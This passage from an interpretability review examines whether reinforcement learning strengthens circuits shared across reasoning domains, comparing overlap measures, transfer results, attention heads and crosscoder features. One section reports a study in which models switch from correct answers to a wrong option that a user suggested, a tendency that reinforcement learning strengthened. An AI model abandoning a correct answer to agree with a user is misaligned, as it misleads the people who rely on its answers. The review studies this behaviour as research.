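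A circuit can be accurate in isolation and still omit steps that the model normally takes. The smallest circuit in the paper has three edges: from the input to the first MLP block, from that block to the values of head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output. On its own, it is right 86.7% of the time. But none of these edges supplies the head's queries or keys, so the circuit doesn't determine which name the head attends to. The head probably lowers each name's score according to how often the name occurs, which favors the right answer because the wrong name occurs twice. The full circuit that Wang and colleagues described instead detects the repeated name and steers later heads away from it.

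When the researchers treated the two orders of the names as separate tasks, they could find accurate circuits without any of these three edges. When they mixed the two orders, no circuit without the three edges exceeded 80%. Whether an edge seems indispensable can thus depend on which prompts count as one task, and "checking a proof" covers far more varied cases than two orders of names.

Despite these doubts, the results support the conclusion from Makou and colleagues' copying task that low edge overlap doesn't show that the mechanisms are separate. Two searches on proofs alone might find circuits that differ from each other as much as a proof circuit differs from a program circuit.

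Interpreting the overlap between the circuits for proofs and programs therefore requires an upper and a lower reference point. We could split the proofs into two halves, find a circuit for each, and use their overlap as the upper one. The lower one would be the overlap between proofs and an unrelated task. Suppose these are 0.45 and 0.15. If proofs and programs overlap by 0.43, their circuits share almost as much as the circuits for two sets of proofs. If they overlap by 0.17, most of what they share is probably common to all tasks. All the circuits should be the same size and be found with the same method.

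### Shared nodes and separate edges

Li and Subramani found that unrelated tasks share most of the same components, whereas Kisako and colleagues found that edge circuits clustered by the ability the tasks required. These results are compatible because two circuits can connect the same components differently. For example, an early MLP block might supply information about numbers to one later head and information about grammar to another. The block would then belong to both circuits, but its edge to each head would belong to only one.

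Counting alone explains some of the difference between node and edge overlap. Suppose two circuits contain the same 20 nodes, and each uses a random fifth of the 190 possible connections between them. The node overlap is 1, but the expected edge overlap is 0.2/1.8 ≈ 0.11. The two alternative circuits for the indirect-object task show a similar difference, with a node overlap of 0.642 and an edge overlap of 0.041. Each contains about 70% of the nodes, so we would expect a node overlap of about 0.54 by chance.

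High node overlap with low edge overlap occurs even within a single task, so it is not in itself evidence that two domains are separate. Better evidence would be edges that overlap more within each domain than between domains, even when the prompts within a domain are worded differently. Kisako and colleagues' comparison of digits with number words is closer to this test than a comparison of nodes with edges is. One could run the test by comparing proofs written in symbols with proofs written in ordinary sentences, and then comparing both with programs.

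## What studies of reinforcement learning have compared, and in which units

To show that reinforcement learning strengthens a shared mechanism, researchers have to compare the model across domains and also before and after training. Most of the studies below make only one of these comparisons, and they use different units.

### Transfer between domains

The simplest approach doesn't look inside the model at all. Researchers train a model on one domain and test it on others.

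Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, collected about 92,000 problems whose answers can be checked automatically. The problems cover six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic, questions about tables, and simulation (working out what a piece of code will output, or which input it received). They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time.

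Performance on mathematics, code and science improved even when the training problems came from another domain. Performance on logic, simulation and tables improved much only when models trained on problems of the same kind. Cheng and colleagues suspect that pretraining explains the difference, because it includes far more mathematics, code and science. The simulation result is the most relevant to checking, since working out what a program does is closer to checking the program than writing one is. But some of the simulation tasks were also among the hardest, and the hardest tasks generally gained least from training on other domains.

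Transfer also depended on which mathematics problems the researchers used. In a separate experiment, they trained the 7B model for 200 steps on either a mixture of problems or mainly hard ones. Training mainly on hard problems gave a higher score on the 2024 AIME competition (21.7% against 15.8%) but a lower one on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks (73.1% against 82.3%). Both runs started from the same model, so their initial mechanisms for mathematics and code did not differ between runs.

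In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) used computer-generated puzzles, which provide unlimited training problems. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on one category of puzzle and tested it on others. The table shows some of the results.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic puzzles | Algebra | 23.8% | 52.9% |
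| Algorithmic puzzles | Geometry | 0.8% | 23.2% |
| Algebra | Algorithmic puzzles | 13.5% | 20.7% |
| Games | Algebra | 23.8% | 45.6% |
| Logic | Graph problems | 19.8% | 28.9% |
| Algebra | ARC (grid patterns) | 6.5% | 4.2% |

Stojanovski and colleagues conclude that training develops reasoning skills that transfer between domains. Their result for games makes this explanation less convincing, because the model's accuracy on algebra nearly doubled after training on games even though it learned little about games. Its reward on them levelled off early, and in a related experiment its accuracy on a new game rose only from 0% to 3.3%. Something more general probably improved, such as working in steps or stating the answer in the expected form. The reported accuracies leave out the reward for correct formatting, but a right answer in the wrong form might still have counted as wrong before training.

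Other evidence suggests that a gain in mathematics need not come from better checking. Cheng and colleagues cite studies in which some models improved at mathematics after training with random or incorrect rewards, or on a single example. These effects are much stronger in Qwen models than in others, and both transfer studies used Qwen models.

A lack of transfer is also hard to interpret. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, training on mathematics transferred to code, as mentioned at the start, but training a model to select correct programs helped it only a little with selecting mathematical solutions. The two tasks could use different mechanisms, or they could share one that training on code does little to improve. Training on code may have been less effective because its reward was noisier, since a faulty program can pass an incomplete set of tests.

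Transfer results therefore leave all three hypotheses standing. Even the parallel hypothesis allows transfer, as the constructed head with sharper attention showed.

### Heads that enter circuits during training

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, compared the same model before and after training. Their units were attention heads and MLP blocks, which they selected by scoring edges with EAP-IG, mostly on competition mathematics. They called a head *emergent* if it was in the trained model's circuit but not the original model's.

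Supervised fine-tuning on written solutions added many heads to the circuit of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and most of them stayed. Park and colleagues also trained the model with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same problem. Under GRPO, fewer heads entered the circuit, many later left it, and their number rose and fell with the reward. The researchers interpret this as a search in which training tests heads and keeps the useful ones.

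Some of this movement may come from the method. A circuit contains only the highest-scoring edges, so a head near the cut-off can enter or leave after a very small change. Repeated searches at one checkpoint would show how much the circuit varies without training.

The choice of prompts is another problem. To find the trained model's circuit, Park and colleagues used a clean prompt that began the way that model begins its answers ("Okay, so I have this problem") and a corrupted prompt that began the way the original model does. They swapped the two prompts to find the original model's circuit. A head could therefore count as emergent because it responds to the trained model's style of writing.

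The interventions gave mixed results. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which was trained on a stronger model's written reasoning, ablating emergent heads lowered accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem out of 30. In the 7B version, a similar ablation raised accuracy from 40.0% to 53.3%.

The researchers tested heads that emerged during reinforcement learning by scaling their activations in the original model. The heads came from a circuit found after 100 steps of GRPO. Halving their activations lowered the AIME score from 13.3% to 3.3% but raised the score on MATH problems from 56 to 63. Amplifying them by 30% also raised the MATH score, to 60. It would be surprising for both changes to help if these heads performed an operation that MATH problems need.

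This study can't distinguish the three hypotheses, because it doesn't compare circuits for two reasoning domains. Park and colleagues also acknowledge that polysemantic components could affect their analysis.

### Units located in one domain and amplified in another

In *From Outcome to Representation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared domains instead of training stages. Their units were sparse features and single entries of the residual stream, which they call neurons. Their method, Integrated Policy Gradient, uses a calculation from reinforcement learning but does not change the model's weights.

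In reinforcement learning, a policy gradient shows how to change the weights so that successful answers become more likely. Li and colleagues calculate this gradient for the activations instead. A unit's score is roughly

score(i) = sum over tokens t of h_t,i × average of [A_t × ∂ log p(a_t) / ∂h_t,i].

Here h_t,i is the unit's activation at token t, and p(a_t) is the probability of the token that the model wrote there. The *advantage* A_t is positive if the answer did better than expected and negative if it did worse. The average covers several points between zero and the actual activation. A unit therefore scores highly if it makes the tokens of successful solutions more likely, including tokens written long before the final answer.

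To compare datasets, Li and colleagues used the *Dice coefficient*,

D(A, B) = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|).

The neurons selected on four datasets had pairwise Dice scores between 0.50 and 0.69, compared with 0.08 to 0.14 for random selections. The highest score was between two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and MATH500, while the score between GSM8K and the science questions in GPQA was 0.50. Dice scores are higher than Jaccard scores for the same partial overlap. Converting them with J = D/(2 − D) gives about 0.33 to 0.53 for the selected neurons and 0.04 to 0.08 for the random ones.

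An ablation gives better evidence of specificity than this comparison with random selections. Removing the selected sparse features lowered accuracy on MATH500 from 63.0% to 28.8%, but lowered the score on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, only from 12.1 to 10.8.

The researchers then tested transfer in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. Amplifying neurons selected on MATH500 raised accuracy on HumanEval from 11.6% to 21.3%. When they instead chose neurons by the size of their activations, accuracy reached only 12.8%, so the gain didn't come just from amplifying the most active neurons.

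The neurons amplified for commonsense questions were selected on HumanEval, not on mathematics. Accuracy rose from 21.1% to 22.7%. The questions have five options, so both scores are close to the 20% expected from guessing and provide little evidence about shared reasoning.

The improvement on code fits the shared hypothesis, but amplification shows only that the neurons can help with code, not that the model normally relies on them for it. A mathematics model that solves 12% of short programming tasks may also be failing others for simple reasons, such as not writing its answer as a usable program. The neurons could also carry different signals in mathematics and code, so the result doesn't rule out the parallel hypothesis.

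The study doesn't compare a model before and after reinforcement learning, and its closest test involves distillation. Amplifying the neurons selected in the Qwen model also helped in the distilled DeepSeek model, where it raised accuracy on MATH500 from 60.6% to 63.8%. Some neurons may therefore remain useful through further training.

### How tied scores can create a shared circuit

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, examined how much such results depend on the method of comparison. They trained small transformers to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

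Four *atomic* tasks each required one rule, and five *compositional* tasks required several. In one atomic task, the model had proofs of p and q and had to prove "p and q". In a related compositional task, it had to prove "(p and q) or r" from the same facts. Names and irrelevant facts varied between examples, but the rules stayed the same.

Some of the models were dense, meaning that all their weights could be used. Others were *weight-sparse*, with 25% to 90% of their weights held at zero during training, which tends to produce smaller and more readable circuits. After supervised training, the researchers trained the models with GRPO on compositional problems only.

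The main overlap comparison was between a dense model and a 75% sparse one on the same tasks, both after reinforcement learning. It did not compare domains or stages of training. Sheng and Fu counted each head's connections in a circuit and took the ten heads with the most. They also compared groups of connections that had the same layer, component types and role in the atomic and compositional circuits. The table gives the average Jaccard overlaps.

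| Unit and rule | Correct predictions | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, ties broken in numerical order | 0.666 | 0.554 |
| Heads, ties broken at random | 0.028 | 0.027 |
| Groups of connections | 0.163 | 0.142 |
| Groups of connections, random baseline | 0.155 | 0.137 |

The high overlap between heads came largely from how the method broke ties. Suppose that 100 heads in each model have the same number of connections and only ten can be selected. If we take them in numerical order, we get heads 1 to 10 both times and an overlap of 1, however much the models differ. If we draw ten at random for each model, the two sets share about one head out of the 19 they contain in total, an overlap of roughly 0.05.

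A separate analysis scored individual weights and had no ties at the cut-off. The overlap between heads was 0.006, about what is expected by chance. The selected weights were still important, since ablating them did more damage than ablating random ones in 16 of 18 cases.

Low overlap between these two models is unsurprising, because training does not require head 12 of one model to do the same job as head 12 of another. In an example that Sheng and Fu examined in both models, information followed a similar route through different components. An attention pattern selected a small group of values, and later MLP blocks used the result to favour the correct rule. These are different circuits under the component criterion but might be the same circuit under the computation criterion. When researchers compare one model before and after training, its heads correspond, but ties can inflate the overlap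 in the same way.

Sheng and Fu's ranking of their training conditions by circuit size was more stable. It stayed the same when they repeated the extraction or represented queries and keys differently. But the ranking compares only size, and two circuits of equal size may have no components in common.

### What compositional proofs add to atomic ones

Sheng and Fu also asked whether a compositional circuit reuses the circuits for its separate rules. Their *bridge fraction* is the share of the compositional circuit's components that are in none of those circuits. If an "and–or" circuit has 80 components and 60 of them belong to the circuits for "and" or "or", its bridge fraction is 0.25.

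One study compared the effect of reinforcement learning on models whose supervised training had followed a full curriculum, used only atomic tasks, or used only compositional tasks. Reinforcement learning helped most after the full curriculum, raising accuracy on compositional tasks from 43.8% to 68.5% for models trained on moderately varied examples and from 46.7% to 78.0% for models trained on more varied ones. The bridge fraction was 0.343 for the first group and 0.161 for the second, compared with at most 0.054 in the other conditions.

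This association is based on only two conditions, and the one with the larger gain had the smaller bridge fraction. The fractions describe the models only after reinforcement learning, so they don't show that this training added the bridge components.

In one sparse model, ablating the bridge components lowered accuracy on the compositional tasks from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94.0%, depending on the task. Accuracy on the atomic tasks stayed at 99.5% or higher, as we would expect, because bridge components are by definition outside the circuits that can perform those tasks. Results varied by task when bridge components were compared with other components of similar location and score.

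The experiments suggest that combining rules requires more than the components that apply each rule separately. Proofs and programs might share a mechanism for checking single steps but use separate mechanisms to combine the results. But every task in the study is a proof, so the results don't rule out any of the three hypotheses for proofs and programs.

### Following one circuit through the stages of training

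The most developed comparison of training stages concerns how models follow misleading cues, not how they reason. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue that pointed to a wrong option, such as a user's remark "I think the answer is B." Models often switched from a correct answer to the suggested one, which the researchers call a *flip*.

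They used four kinds of cue: a user's suggestion, a fake earlier answer from the model, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and an earlier example with a wrong label. For each model, they chose the eight heads that individually reversed the most flips. They then replaced all eight heads' outputs at the last token with their outputs on the same question without the cue.

In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, this reversed 69% to 92% of held-out flips, while random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. In two models, heads chosen without using one kind of cue still reversed 60% to 98% of the flips caused by that cue. This is good evidence of reuse, since the selection method didn't require the heads to work for every cue. The effect was less concentrated in Qwen-2.5-14B.

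Most of these heads' contribution seems to predate assistant training. When the researchers copied the original model's query and output weights for these heads into the trained model, its behaviour hardly changed. Training did change the format in which the model followed cues. The original Llama model followed them in plain text but rarely in chat format. Fine-tuning it on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none with cues, made it follow cues in chats as well. Patching the same eight heads reversed 54% to 73% of the resulting flips.

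This resembles the domain-gated hypothesis, with the text format acting as the gate. The comparison is imperfect because the original model rarely answered correctly in chat format, so it had few correct answers to lose.

Gupta and colleagues studied reinforcement learning in two model families, Tulu-3 and OLMo-2, whose developers have released checkpoints from successive training stages. They compared the final checkpoint with the one just before reinforcement learning, which had been trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The cue's effect on the probability of the wrong option was larger after reinforcement learning in 12 of 13 tests, and 11 of those increases were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

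They then ran each checkpoint with the attention weights that the other produced on the same prompt, changing only six middle layers. The result is expressed as

M = (cue effect after the swap − original cue effect) / (other checkpoint's cue effect − original cue effect).

For example, suppose a cue raises the probability of a wrong answer by 0.30 before reinforcement learning and by 0.40 afterwards. If the increase is 0.37 when the earlier checkpoint is given the later one's attention weights, M is 0.7. In the 7B and 8B models, M was between 0.61 and 0.73 for suggested answers, in both directions.

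The controls support a special but not exclusive role for these layers. In Tulu, some random sets of layers moved 0.63 to 0.74 of the difference, so the middle layers failed a test the researchers had set in advance. Those random sets included a layer with an important head from the circuit. In a second round that excluded such layers, all 20 random sets in each model stayed below 0.3 in absolute value.

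Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have strengthened cue-following largely by changing where the middle layers attend. These changes extended beyond the heads that attend most to the suggested letter. Adjusting attention in those heads alone did not move Tulu towards the other checkpoint and moved OLMo less than half the way.

In this narrow setting, the evidence favours a set of heads that the different cues share and that training makes more influential. But the heads could carry different cues along different directions. The finding is also hard to extend to reasoning, because picking up a suggested letter is much simpler than judging whether a step follows. Even in cue-following, the circuit played only a modest role when the model wrote free-form answers.

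The same design could test reuse across domains. Researchers could train a model on mathematics, then swap attention weights between the earlier and later checkpoints while the model checks programs. If the swap changed how often the model caught faults, training on mathematics would have altered attention weights that the model also uses to check programs.

### Features before and after training

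*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the question about reasoning because it compares training stages and several kinds of task. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning, and separate copies with supervised fine-tuning on the same data. They tested the models on mathematics, science and commonsense questions.

One comparison of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning used sparse features as its unit and found them with a *crosscoder*. This is a sparse autoencoder that describes the activations of several models with one set of features but gives each model its own decoder directions. Because the models share these features, there is no need to match features from separate dictionaries. Supervised fine-tuning quickly introduced many specialised features, while reinforcement learning made smaller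 changes and kept most of the original representation.

To find features behind the wider improvement, Shi and colleagues used questions that the original model got wrong and the reinforcement-learning model got right. For each task, they selected features that had become more active at the final token, and kept only those selected in every task. Disabling these features made the trained models worse across tasks, and amplifying them improved the original models.

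This supports the idea that reinforcement learning strengthens some features that several tasks use. It doesn't show how much of the improvement is shared, because the method keeps only the features that appear in all tasks. If 100 features changed in each of two tasks and five were common to both, the method would return those five. The other 95 in each task could still belong to parallel mechanisms.

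The shared features might also have more to do with answering than with reasoning. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 20.1% on five-option commonsense questions, about chance, and 50.5% after reinforcement learning. Part of that gain could come from learning to give a usable answer. The earlier findings on reasoning features that respond to wording are another reason for caution.

Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* that when two models have very similar activations, training a crosscoder determines the sum of their encoders much better than the difference between them, so reading each model through its own encoder can produce differences that are largely accidental. Shi and colleagues scored features using separate readings of this kind, so their scores may be affected if their models were similarly close.

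Yu and colleagues avoided the problem by using the same combined encoder to read both checkpoints. They studied on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own solutions and a stronger model scores every token. In three experiments on mathematics, over 98% of frequently used features changed how often they were active by less than 20%. A feature for "Wait" was active 35% less often with one teacher.

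That teacher was a version of the student trained with reinforcement learning, and the crosscoder found no features that belonged mainly to the teacher. This suggests that the training mostly changed how the model used existing features. The result fits all three hypotheses, since a model could adjust existing features separately for each domain. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) also uses crosscoders to study reinforcement learning, but only for tool use.

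### What a subspace test would add

None of these studies tests whether proofs and programs use the same subspace before and after reinforcement learning. Researchers could test this by learning four subspaces, one for each domain at each checkpoint, from matched pairs of valid and faulty steps. They could then use the transfer ratio τ introduced earlier to measure how well the proof subspace works for swaps between programs.

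Suppose training a model on proofs makes it better at checking programs. If τ were 0.8 both before and after training, the improvement could plausibly have come through a shared subspace. If τ stayed at 0.1, the directions would probably be separate, and sharper attention or a change in answer format would better explain the improvement. If τ rose from 0.1 to 0.6, training might have connected previously separate mechanisms. Counting heads could give the same result in all three cases.

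The researchers would also need to test the subspace found before training in the trained model. If it no longer worked for proofs either, the relevant directions would have moved, so its failure to transfer to programs would not by itself show that the two domains had separated. Repeating the search at each checkpoint would show how much τ varies when the model stays the same.

The cue-following circuit would be easier to start with because its heads are already known. Researchers could find the directions along which those heads carry a user's suggestion, then copy that signal into a prompt where the cue is an irrelevant fact. If the model switched to the suggested option at both checkpoints, the two cues would share directions as well as heads. Researchers could then use the same swap to test whether reinforcement learning had strengthened the signal itself or only the attention that carries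 it.
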